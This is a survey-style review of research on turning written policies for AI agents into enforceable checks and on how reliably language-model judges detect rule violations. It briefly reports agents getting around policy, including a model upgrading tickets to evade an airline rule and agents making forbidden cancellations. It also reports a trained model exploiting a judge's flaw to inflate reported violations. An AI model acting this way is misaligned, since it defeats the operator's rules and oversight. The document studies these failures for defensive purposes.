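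Fang and colleagues report that the system's formulas agreed with the reference on 82.7% and 84.9% of sampled traces in two datasets, compared with 70.3% and 73.6% for the best earlier system. The ambiguity detector seems to be the important part. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, recognised ambiguity with 43% to 55% accuracy, about what guessing would achieve if half the sentences were ambiguous. People with basic training reached 72%, and the detector reached 93.1%. However, GPT-4o had created the ambiguous sentences by altering clear ones, and the detector was trained on sentences made in the same way, so it may be less accurate on ambiguities that people introduce by accident. The general-purpose models are also old now.

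The system can still make a mistake after asking the right questions. In the paper's own example, the user wants signal $x_2$ to "decrease 0.5" for 30 seconds, starting when signal $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

The formula is wrong in two ways, even though the user answered both questions. Its subscripts are times in seconds from the start, so if $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula imposes a constraint from 0 to 30 seconds, when the user wants one from 100 to 130. It also requires $x_2$ to be below 0.5, which isn't the same as falling by 0.5.

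Another way to decide when to ask is to translate the same sentence repeatedly. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports a test that translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times. The translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. One cause was a pair of rules for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400", which made it unclear which rule applied at exactly 200. After the system helped to reword the requirements, none of the 64 produced conflicting translations. This shows that the model interpreted the new wording consistently, but not that the wording matched what the machine's designers wanted.

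### When several translations agree

Agreement between translations might suggest that the translation is right, if disagreement suggests ambiguity. Amazon sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), that is based partly on this idea. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that ARc achieves a "soundness" above 99%.

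ARc checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules about numbers, categories and true-or-false conditions, rather than temporal logic. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and a program checks whether the translations are equivalent. By default, ARc can approve the answer only if all three agree and the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.

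A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines soundness as follows:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

ARc wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a score of 99.4%. But the denominator includes every answer that ARc didn't approve, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. ARc approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those was wrong. It withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 85%. It left some of these undecided and wrongly rejected others, but the published table doesn't separate the two groups.

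An and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off in regulated industries, since a company can revise an answer that ARc doesn't approve or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of automatic revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. For an agent, though, a check that delayed 85% of permitted actions would leave the user with most of the work.

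The cross-check reduced errors. With a single translation, ARc made 27 wrong approvals and 317 correct ones. When three translations had to match, it still made 10 wrong approvals, and its correct approvals fell to 169.

One reason is that the three models translate only the question and the answer. They all use the same translation of the policy, which nobody had reviewed in the main test. Suppose ARc had translated the deletion clause to require approval only for archiving and always permit deletion. All three models could then correctly translate the answer "the agent may delete the drafts without asking", and ARc would approve it.

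Having three models translate the policy might not solve this, because all three could misinterpret an ambiguous clause in the same way.

Saha and colleagues' results show that models can agree on a wrong translation. Their system compares formulas from four generators (two models, each at two settings), finds traces on which the formulas differ, and has model judges decide which traces the rule allows. The generators then revise their formulas and try again. On short benchmark sentences, all four formulas had the same meaning before any revision in 86.7% of cases. On 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, the figure was 25.0%.

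After revision, the system reached an agreed formula for 107 of the 108 sections. One of these was true of every trace, so it prohibited nothing. For each of the other 106, reviewers judged whether one trace that violated the formula also broke the law. They answered yes for 89 formulas but not for the other 17. Some of the 17 may still be right, because the reviewers were told to answer yes only if they were sure. Checking one trace per formula also can't show that the 89 are right.

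People can correct a policy translation before anyone relies on it. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy, which says a passenger may be entitled to a refund if departure "is delayed by at least 5 hours" but doesn't say whether a passenger who waited and took the flight still qualifies. The translation also missed exceptions that appeared in a different part of the document from the general rule. Correcting it took several person-hours. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers that ARc approved rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. However, only about a third of the cases were new to the people who made the corrections.

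## How are agents' written policies turned into checks that run?

A check that can stop an agent must allow or block each tool call before it runs, so it has to combine the translated policy with a record of what has happened so far. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a program that does this, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They tested it partly on the simulated airline in τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 had upgraded basic economy tickets to be able to change them.

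### From prose to a blocked cancellation

The airline's policy lets a customer cancel in four situations: the ticket is in business class, the airline has cancelled the flight, the customer booked within the past 24 hours, or the customer has travel insurance and a reason that it covers, such as bad weather. FORGE needs this policy in Datalog, a language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts, such as "reservation R7 has insurance", and rules for deriving new facts from them. In simplified form, the cancellation policy looks like this:

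```
Deny(a) :- Cancels(a, r), not MayCancel(r).
MayCancel(r) :- BusinessClass(r).
MayCancel(r) :- AirlineCancelled(r).
MayCancel(r) :- BookedInPastDay(r).
MayCancel(r) :- Insured(r), CoveredReason(r).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Rules with the same left side are alternatives, so `MayCancel` holds if any one of the last four rules applies.

Suppose a customer without insurance booked an economy ticket three weeks ago and now wants to cancel, saying the booking was an accident. When the agent calls the cancellation tool, FORGE pauses the call and collects facts about the call, the user's identity, and the earlier messages and tool results that the call may depend on. None of the `MayCancel` rules applies. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so `not MayCancel(r)` holds and FORGE derives `Deny`. FORGE then blocks the call, tells the agent why, and lets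 it try something else. The median decision took less than a millisecond in tests with 32 agents running at once.

A policy can also contain `Allow` rules. If FORGE derives both `Allow` and `Deny` for a call, it blocks the call. If it derives neither, it applies the default that the operator has chosen for calls that no rule covers.

Datalog suits rules about chains of dependence, such as an email based on a summary of a confidential file. But it has no operators for time, so a rule like "no more than five refunds an hour" requires extra bookkeeping with timestamps.

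Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) completed an average of 81.5% of the airline tasks with a handwritten Datalog policy in force, compared with 74.7% without it, although Gemini scored slightly lower with the policy. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those.

### Choices made in the translation

Writing these rules meant settling questions that the prose leaves open. "After the user has approved", for example, has a different plausible meaning in each of three cases. The airline's policy requires the customer to confirm before the agent changes a reservation. The Datalog version accepts a confirmation of any reservation from any earlier point in the conversation, so a "yes" to one reservation also counts for the next. In the version for a simulated shop, an earlier confirmation carries over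 only if it concerned the same order and the agent's proposal matched the details of the tool call. A third policy, for agents that look up drug labels, requires a fresh approval in every session.

The ban on changing basic economy flights also required a choice. The Datalog rule uses the predicate `ReservationHasCabinFresh`, whose name suggests that FORGE checks the latest cabin class on record rather than the class at booking. If so, the rule follows the first of the policy's two readings and would allow Opus 4.5's trick of upgrading before changing the flight.

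The Datalog translations also omit a rule in both the airline's and the shop's written policies that limits the agent to one tool call at a time. With or without FORGE, agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns that used tools for the airline, and in about 20% of such turns for the shop.

Palumbo and colleagues say explicitly that FORGE can't compensate for such omissions. They guarantee that an agent will obey the Datalog policy, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records the facts correctly. FORGE therefore permits any unsafe action that the policy permits, and if the policy lacks a condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent".

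### Validating a translated policy

An operator can have a language model write the Datalog, but someone then has to check it. Palumbo and colleagues check for coverage (every requirement in the prose has at least one rule) and faithfulness (every rule has a requirement that justifies it). Programs can also search the finished policy for contradictions between `Allow` and `Deny` rules, redundant rules, and unexpected conditions that would allow a sensitive action.

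To check coverage, their system splits the prose into numbered requirements and labels each rule with the number of its requirement. A requirement without a rule, or a rule without a requirement, is an error. To check that each rule matches its requirement, a language model first describes the Datalog rule in English without seeing the requirement, then compares the two. Hiding the requirement at first makes the model less likely to read the intended meaning into a faulty rule. The system also compares the rules with recorded runs to catch references to nonexistent fields, because a rule with such a reference never applies and produces no error message. A language model then reads the prose policy and labels each tool call in the recorded runs as permitted or forbidden. The system revises the Datalog until its results match all of these labels, except any the system decides are mistakes.

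Checking a policy's structure would not be enough to catch its errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), researchers planted errors in correct access-control policies, and five tests of the policies' structure caught only 9.2% of the errors.

Palumbo and colleagues had the system translate the airline's policy five times, using recordings of ten tasks, and then ran each translation five times on each of three other tasks. The handwritten policy and two of the translations succeeded in all 15 runs, and the other three translations succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

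Seven of the eight failures were on the same task, where the policy blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. Let $b$ mean business class, $c$ that the airline cancelled the flight, $n$ a new booking, $i$ insurance and $r$ a covered reason. The first formula below is the airline's policy, and the second shows the main mistake:

$$b \lor c \lor n \lor (i \land r)$$

$$r \land (b \lor c \lor n \lor i)$$

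The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation, but the airline requires one only from customers who rely on insurance. A business-class passenger who changes their mind can therefore cancel under the airline's policy but not under the faulty translations. Some translations also added a requirement, absent from the policy, that the customer's most recent message confirm the cancellation.

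The mistake also made a flaw in the predicate for $r$ matter. In both the handwritten and the translated policies, this predicate failed to recognise the reason as the customer in this task phrased it. The flaw did no harm under the handwritten policy, because the customer qualified in another way.

All five translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded call. But the recordings included only three attempts to cancel, and the judge marked all three as forbidden, so a policy that banned cancellation altogether would have agreed just as well. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so they could have misread the policy in the same way. An operator could reduce the first risk by including, for each rule, at least one call that it should block and a similar one that it should allow, much like the distinguishing traces used to choose between temporal logic formulas.

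The test had three tasks, which can exercise only a few of the policy's several dozen rules. The benchmark mostly scores the final state of the airline's database, so a translation that omitted a rule about the order of steps could still get full marks.

Companies can already buy a service of this kind. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a feature that converts plain English into Cedar, Amazon's policy language, and checks an agent's tool calls against the result. Rules can refer to earlier events. One example in the documentation permits an agent to transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour. AWS validates each draft against the list of available tools and uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These checks would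 probably not catch a translation of the deletion clause that required approval only for archiving, since that policy is neither impossible to satisfy nor obviously too permissive.

### Templates for the rules of skills

Agents increasingly load "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. The instructions often include rules, such as checking a backup before deleting the originals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, present a system that turns these rules into checks by fitting them to six templates:

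| Template | Meaning | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens | Never overwrite the original file |
| Precedence | A happens only after B | Delete only after approval |
| Response | B follows every A | Log every payment |
| Bounded response | B follows every A within a set number of events | Report an error within the next two steps |
| Resolution | Only the state at the end of the run counts | Deliver a spreadsheet without formula errors |
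| Until | After A, C is forbidden until B | After a failed login, send nothing until the user responds |

Two parts of a template can refer to the same value. For example, a precedence rule can require approval of file $x$ before the agent deletes file $x$. For rules that fit no template, VIGIL also accepts general formulas built from "always", "earlier" and "later".

VIGIL first converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events with their inputs and results. A language model then drafts the formal rules, but it may use only actions, input names and values that occurred in that run. If it can't express a rule in those terms, it must answer "Unsupported". Other software rejects invalid drafts and passes the rest to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver tests each rule and identifies any call that broke it.

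The instruction to answer "Unsupported" is better than letting the model guess, but it could hide violations that consist of a missing event. Suppose an agent deletes files in a run without any approval. In VIGIL's formal language, a condition about an action that never occurred is false, so a rule requiring approval would correctly flag the deletions. But the model might find no approval among the events and answer "Unsupported", and the rule would then not be applied to that run. Li and colleagues do not discuss this case.

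On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL caught 69 of the 72 that broke a rule and raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 that did not. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a model judge with the same specification and the full trace, caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. Connecting rules to the inputs of tool calls was essential, because VIGIL caught only 46 when it had access to the name of the tool the agent had used but not to inputs such as the file it had used the tool on.

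Some errors came from translating written rules into checks. One skill had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single event. Other errors came from incomplete traces. In one run, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the trace showed only that the agent had run the script.

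These results apply to rules that were suitable for checking. Li and colleagues looked for skills with enforceable rules, left out general standards of quality, and discarded runs whose specification was ambiguous. They don't report how often the model answered "Unsupported". An operator would need that figure, because a system that catches 96% of violations is much less useful if it can express only a fifth of the operator's rules.

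In a further 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. Sometimes the written rules were at fault. A set of skills from Cloudflare contained a conflict, because an example broke the set's own rule about handling secrets. A set from NVIDIA had an omission, because nothing limited how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors. None of the six cases that Li and colleagues list involves a sentence that could be read two ways.

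### When prose and policy agree

Both systems leave open what would make a translation correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, proposes a test, which it calls mutual entailment. The prose and the formal policy must agree on every authorisation decision in every state that the system can reach. If $S$ is the set of reachable states, and $N(s,a)$ and $P(s,a)$ are the verdicts of the prose and the formal policy on action $a$ in state $s$, the test is

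$$\forall s \in S\; \forall a:\; N(s,a) = P(s,a)$$

The faulty airline translations fail this test because the two verdicts differ when a business-class customer wants to cancel without a covered reason. Palumbo and colleagues' comparison with a judge amounts to a partial version of the test. It uses a few recorded states instead of $S$ and a model's judgment instead of $N$.

Nobody can carry out the full test directly. A program can compute $P(s,a)$, but prose is ambiguous, so $N(s,a)$ may not have a single value. For the deletion clause, one reading forbids deletion without approval and the other permits it. A program that chose between them would have to interpret the prose, and according to the paper, its answer would only be probable. The set of cases is also very large, because agents can combine tools in new ways and visit any web address, and what the user wants can change during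 the task.

The paper therefore divides the work into three open problems: grounding, checkability and synthesis. Grounding has to cover even concepts that the prose mentions but does not define. Checkability is the question of whether restricting the prose or the formal language could make the comparison reliable enough to be useful. VIGIL's templates and structured English are both such restrictions, though neither came with evidence about the full test. Synthesis means building a translator with a known limit on how far its policy can diverge from the prose, and updating the policy as the task develops. Current translators have no such limit, and on one benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

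FORGE requires the operator to set the policy before the agent starts, which avoids the need to update it but means it can't adapt to each request. Palumbo and colleagues contrast FORGE with Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that systems that adapt their policies are circular if the same model writes the policy and is governed by it. It suggests either showing the user a readable summary of the permissions to approve, narrow or reject, which takes up the user's attention, or preparing templates for common tasks, which is less flexible.

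### "Do not share sensitive data"

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses this rule to show why grounding is difficult. Whether data is sensitive depends on the context. A salary is ordinary in a payroll report but sensitive in an email to a client. A tool call has no field that records whether its data is sensitive, so a formal policy containing the predicate `Sensitive` is incomplete until someone supplies a test for it. "Share" also needs a definition, because it might include telling a colleague or typing a name into a search engine.

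The operator can substitute something that the system can observe, such as a list of labelled files:

```
Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Sensitive(a).
Sensitive(e) :- ReadsLabelledFile(e).
Sensitive(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Sensitive(f).
```

The last rule applies repeatedly. A summary of a labelled file is sensitive, and so is an email based on the summary. The operator can now read the list, correct it and predict the verdict, none of which is possible with the bare word "sensitive". But the new rule differs from the old one in both directions, as these invented cases show:

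| What the agent emails to a client | Probable intention | Labelled files |
|---|---|---|
| A salary table from a labelled file | forbid | block |
| The office address from the same file | permit | block |
| A colleague's illness, mentioned in a chat | forbid | permit |
| An invoice from an unlabelled file | permit | permit |

Labelling parts of files, or labelling chats as well as files, would fix some of these errors, but each refinement takes the operator more work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that no one has adopted a related practice, labelling sources by how far an agent should trust them, because the labels don't match the way users think.

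Labels also spread, because a language model combines everything in its input and a cautious system has to assume that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. After a few steps, almost everything the agent writes may count as sensitive. Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy that labelled the agent's whole context in this way. Agents completed 83.7% of ordinary office, banking and travel tasks without a runtime policy and 33.2% with this one. With a more precise policy, which checked where each input to a tool call came from, they completed 62.5%. The labels marked untrusted material as well as confidential material, so these results do not measure the effect of sensitivity labels alone.

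An operator can restore some of the lost work by authorising exceptions, which security researchers call declassification. For example, a manager might release the office address from a labelled file. But the manager has to judge whether the address is sensitive, which is the judgment the labels were meant to replace.

Another substitute is to have a language model decide whether the predicate holds. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, a manager asks an assistant when a colleague is free, and the policy forbids revealing why the colleague is busy. The Datalog rule sends the draft reply to a model, which checks whether it gives reasons, such as a medical appointment. FORGE blocked a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner, and allowed a second that gave only the times. A list of files could not have been used to separate the two drafts, because the colleague's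 free hours and the reasons for the busy ones came from the same conversations. But Palumbo and colleagues describe this kind of check as inherently probabilistic, and if the model misses a cleverly worded reason, FORGE will deliver the reply.

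## How reliably can a language model judge whether a prose rule was followed?

A model judge is given the rule, the trace and a question. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used such a prompt to check a simulated flight-booking assistant. The prompt contained the text of one policy, part of the conversation and the results of the agent's tool calls. The judge had to answer VIOLATION or NO_VIOLATION and explain its answer in one sentence.

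Researchers test judges for consistency, agreement and correctness. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same case again. It agrees with another judge, or with a person, if both give the same verdict. It is correct if its verdict is right, which someone has to establish by other means. Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is very weak evidence of correctness.

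### Consistent but wrong

The language model judge that Mishra and colleagues used gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when they repeated the question. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed about only one, but the judge agreed with them on just 39.6% of the other 207. It reported violations in 77% of the cases, while the researchers found them in 20%.

One of the policies required explicit confirmation before any change to a booking, much like the deletion clause. The judge reported violations of this policy in the labelled cases, but none was real. The agent hardly ever changed a booking, so it rarely needed confirmation. Mishra and colleagues had also used the judge's verdicts to train a second model to provoke violations. During one training run, this model learned to exploit the judge's mistake. Reported violations of the confirmation policy rose from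 133 to 302, but a program that looked for unconfirmed changes found none.

A judge that follows any fixed habit will be consistent, whether or not its verdicts are correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but the order of the answers influenced it more than it influenced most other judges.

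*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which compares a judge's verdicts on single rules with its verdict on the whole set of rules. A judge that finds a violation of one rule should also find a violation of the set. If it finds no violation but is unsure about one rule, it should be unsure about the set. An operator can run this test without knowing the correct verdicts.

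### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often just because both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is one of the scales behind the earlier figures on which 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each gave its verdicts at random but at its usual rates, then

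$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 assessed the work of agents that write tools for finding faults in programs. It agreed with the majority of three people on 92.67% of items. The model and the majority each gave a positive verdict a little over half the time, so chance alone would have produced 50.60% agreement. Kappa is therefore $(0.9267 - 0.5060)/(1 - 0.5060)$, or 0.85, which is high.

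*AgentLTL* (2026) shows how much the correction can matter. A model judge and a program each decided whether agents' answers had support in their tool results, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge said yes for only 6.4% of the answers and the program for 20.9%, so two random guessers with the same habits would have agreed almost as often:

$$p_e = 0.064 \times 0.209 + 0.936 \times 0.791 \approx 0.754$$

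Kappa is only 0.09. This doesn't show that the judge was wrong, because it may have required more support than the program did.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether a panel of judges corrects the errors of its members. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

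All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The models gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ judges from $\bar\phi$, the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

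The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

Neither result comes from rules about agents, and Kohli's models date from 2025 or earlier. But newer models can share biases too. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked models, including some from the GPT-6 generation, to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. The models fell into two groups, one that tended to blame early steps and one that tended to blame late steps or find no mistake. Agreement within a group therefore made the models look more reliable than they were.

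### Three judges of one published specification

Models also disagree about what OpenAI's Model Spec requires. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that the spec doesn't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Anthropic's models had expressed in real conversations, and for each pair had a model write a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing the task as asked conflicts with the interests of the business. Models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the two values, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

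Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured or opposed each value. In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Three judges then read the whole Model Spec and marked answers from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42.

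In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude considered the omission itself a failure of factual accuracy. But Claude was more lenient than o3 about an answer explaining how banks assess loans, which o3 faulted for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different interpretations of the Spec, not to oversights.

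They also found that the three judges, by majority vote, faulted all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of the requests where those models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. The researchers take this as a sign of contradictions and unclear wording in the Spec, which is plausible, but all five models may just have handled the hardest requests badly. The requests were designed to be difficult, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

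The choice of judge can change how often a model appears to break rules. *BMMS* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 40 prompts about hard constraints in OpenAI's specification. The main judge found violations in 35.0% of cases, a Google model in 22.5% and an OpenAI model in 42.5%. Switching from the Google judge to the OpenAI one would nearly double the reported violations without any change in GPT-4o's behaviour.

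### Rewriting rules and fixing how to read them

Courts also have to apply unclear rules consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two legal remedies: telling judges how to interpret a rule and rewriting the rule.

They took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five open-weight models decide whether replies in real chatbot conversations obeyed them. They measured disagreement as entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$, then

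$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

The entropy of the verdicts, in bits, is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. One of the worst was the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", where at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of conversations. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula doesn't obviously indicate any desire, so it is unclear whether it breaks this rule.

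The first remedy was to tell all five judges to follow the same strategy, chosen from twelve based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, judges given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. But a strategy that helped with one rule did not always help with another, and only a few reduced disagreement about humanity's benefit.

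For the second remedy, a small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that reduced disagreement. This time the "judges" were a single model following each of the twelve strategies in turn. The researchers tested the results on 5,000 other conversations. These are three of the five rules they rewrote, in shortened form:

| Original | Rewritten | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
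|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone torture or slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy or property rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

The reductions are large, but part of the gain probably comes from the rewritten rules requiring less. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so judges could disagree about whether it obeys the first original rule, but it plainly obeys the rewritten version. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings nevertheless saw no substantial change in meaning.

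Greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge. For example, judges would agree perfectly about the deletion clause if someone rewrote it as "the agent may delete any file without approval".

### Judging what agents did

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges on 2,160 runs from τ²-bench, the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded tickets to get around the airline's policy. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read each transcript without seeing the policy. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's answer key on only 56.2% of runs, mostly because it passed runs that failed under the key.

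The answer key might have been at fault, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs themselves. In 11, the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. In 55, they found nothing wrong. The table shows how different judges did on these runs when they could read the full transcript:

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
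|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The policy made almost no difference to the two older models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also marked most of the correct runs as failures.

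The simple program checked only whether the database changed when the task called for a change and stayed the same otherwise. It had an advantage over the judges because the benchmark supplied whether a change was called for, which a business would have to work out for each kind of request. The program also didn't check what the change was, so it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation.

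Judges do better when they have to find a specific violation. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) generated 318 customer service conversations and planted an average of 3.7 violations in each by secretly changing the agent's instructions. Across three industries, Gemini 3 Pro detected 91% to 95% of the violations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 82% to 90%, and GPT-5 detected 78% to 84%. The researchers selected violations that a model judge had missed, so ordinary ones may be easier to detect.

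Judging a whole conversation correctly was much harder. Gemini 3 Pro identified the relevant rule and gave the right verdict at every turn in only 49% to 57% of conversations. Yang, Yao and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's mistakes and found that it had usually matched the agent's behaviour to the wrong rule. It also rejected paraphrases that the rules allowed, and accepted an agent that kept talking when it should have transferred the customer to a person.

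A judge can also fail because it doesn't receive the evidence. Im had a model check some agents' database changes before they ran, using a shortened record that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status was at character 950, so the record left it out. The checker rejected a legitimate change to the order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order was still pending.

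### How many alarms are real

An operator also needs to know how often the judge's flags are correct, which depends on how rare violations are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of which break a rule, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of compliant actions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant action | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
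| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if $v$ is the share of actions that are violations, $r$ the share of violations the judge catches and $f$ the share of compliant actions it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rv}{rv + f(1-v)}$$

The judge's verdict is correct for 95% of the actions, but a judge that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99%. Kappa between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.25. For half the alarms to be real, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of compliant actions to about 0.9%.

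Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person reviews the alarms, they read 585 actions instead of 10,000 and see 90 of the 100 violations. If each alarm blocks the agent, the judge stops 495 legitimate actions to prevent 90 violations.

A second judge could recheck the 585 alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. Missed violations would rise from 10 to 19. But judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would probably confirm many more than 25 false alarms.

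### What judges can do that formulas can't

Despite these errors, a language model judge can apply words that a formula can't define. For example, it can correctly classify an email to a client about a colleague's illness as sensitive, even if the information came from an unlabelled chat.

Judges can also be very accurate about specific events. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), a judge read transcripts of agents that asked each other for favours. It determined whether an agent had carried out, approved, refused or ignored a request with 98% accuracy (kappa with the researchers' labels was 0.97), and whether the other agent had asked directly with 96% accuracy (kappa 0.92). Agreement was lower on broader questions. When *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compared a model's findings about persuasion, deception and coercion between agents with the answers of 247 people, kappa was 0.45.

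*ScopeBench* (2026) tested how well a judge could tell whether agents had stayed within the limits of their assignments. Five people labelled 100 traces and were unanimous on 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. Across all 100, the judge flagged nine traces in which the majority saw no violation, but one or two people had seen a violation in eight of those nine. The researchers had access to these traces while developing the judge. On a second sample, the judge caught all 36 violations that an expert found, but 14 of its 50 flags were false.

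### Judge error or an unclear rule

The ScopeBench result suggests that one can tell a bad judge from an unclear rule by having several people label the same traces independently. If they agree with each other but the judge disagrees with them, the judge is probably at fault. That was the case with the flight-booking assistant, where kappa was 0.985 between the two researchers but 0.084 between the judge and their shared verdicts.

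A better judge may not help if people disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of chatbot replies, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between pairs of people. On that evidence, the judge was nearly as good as another human reader.

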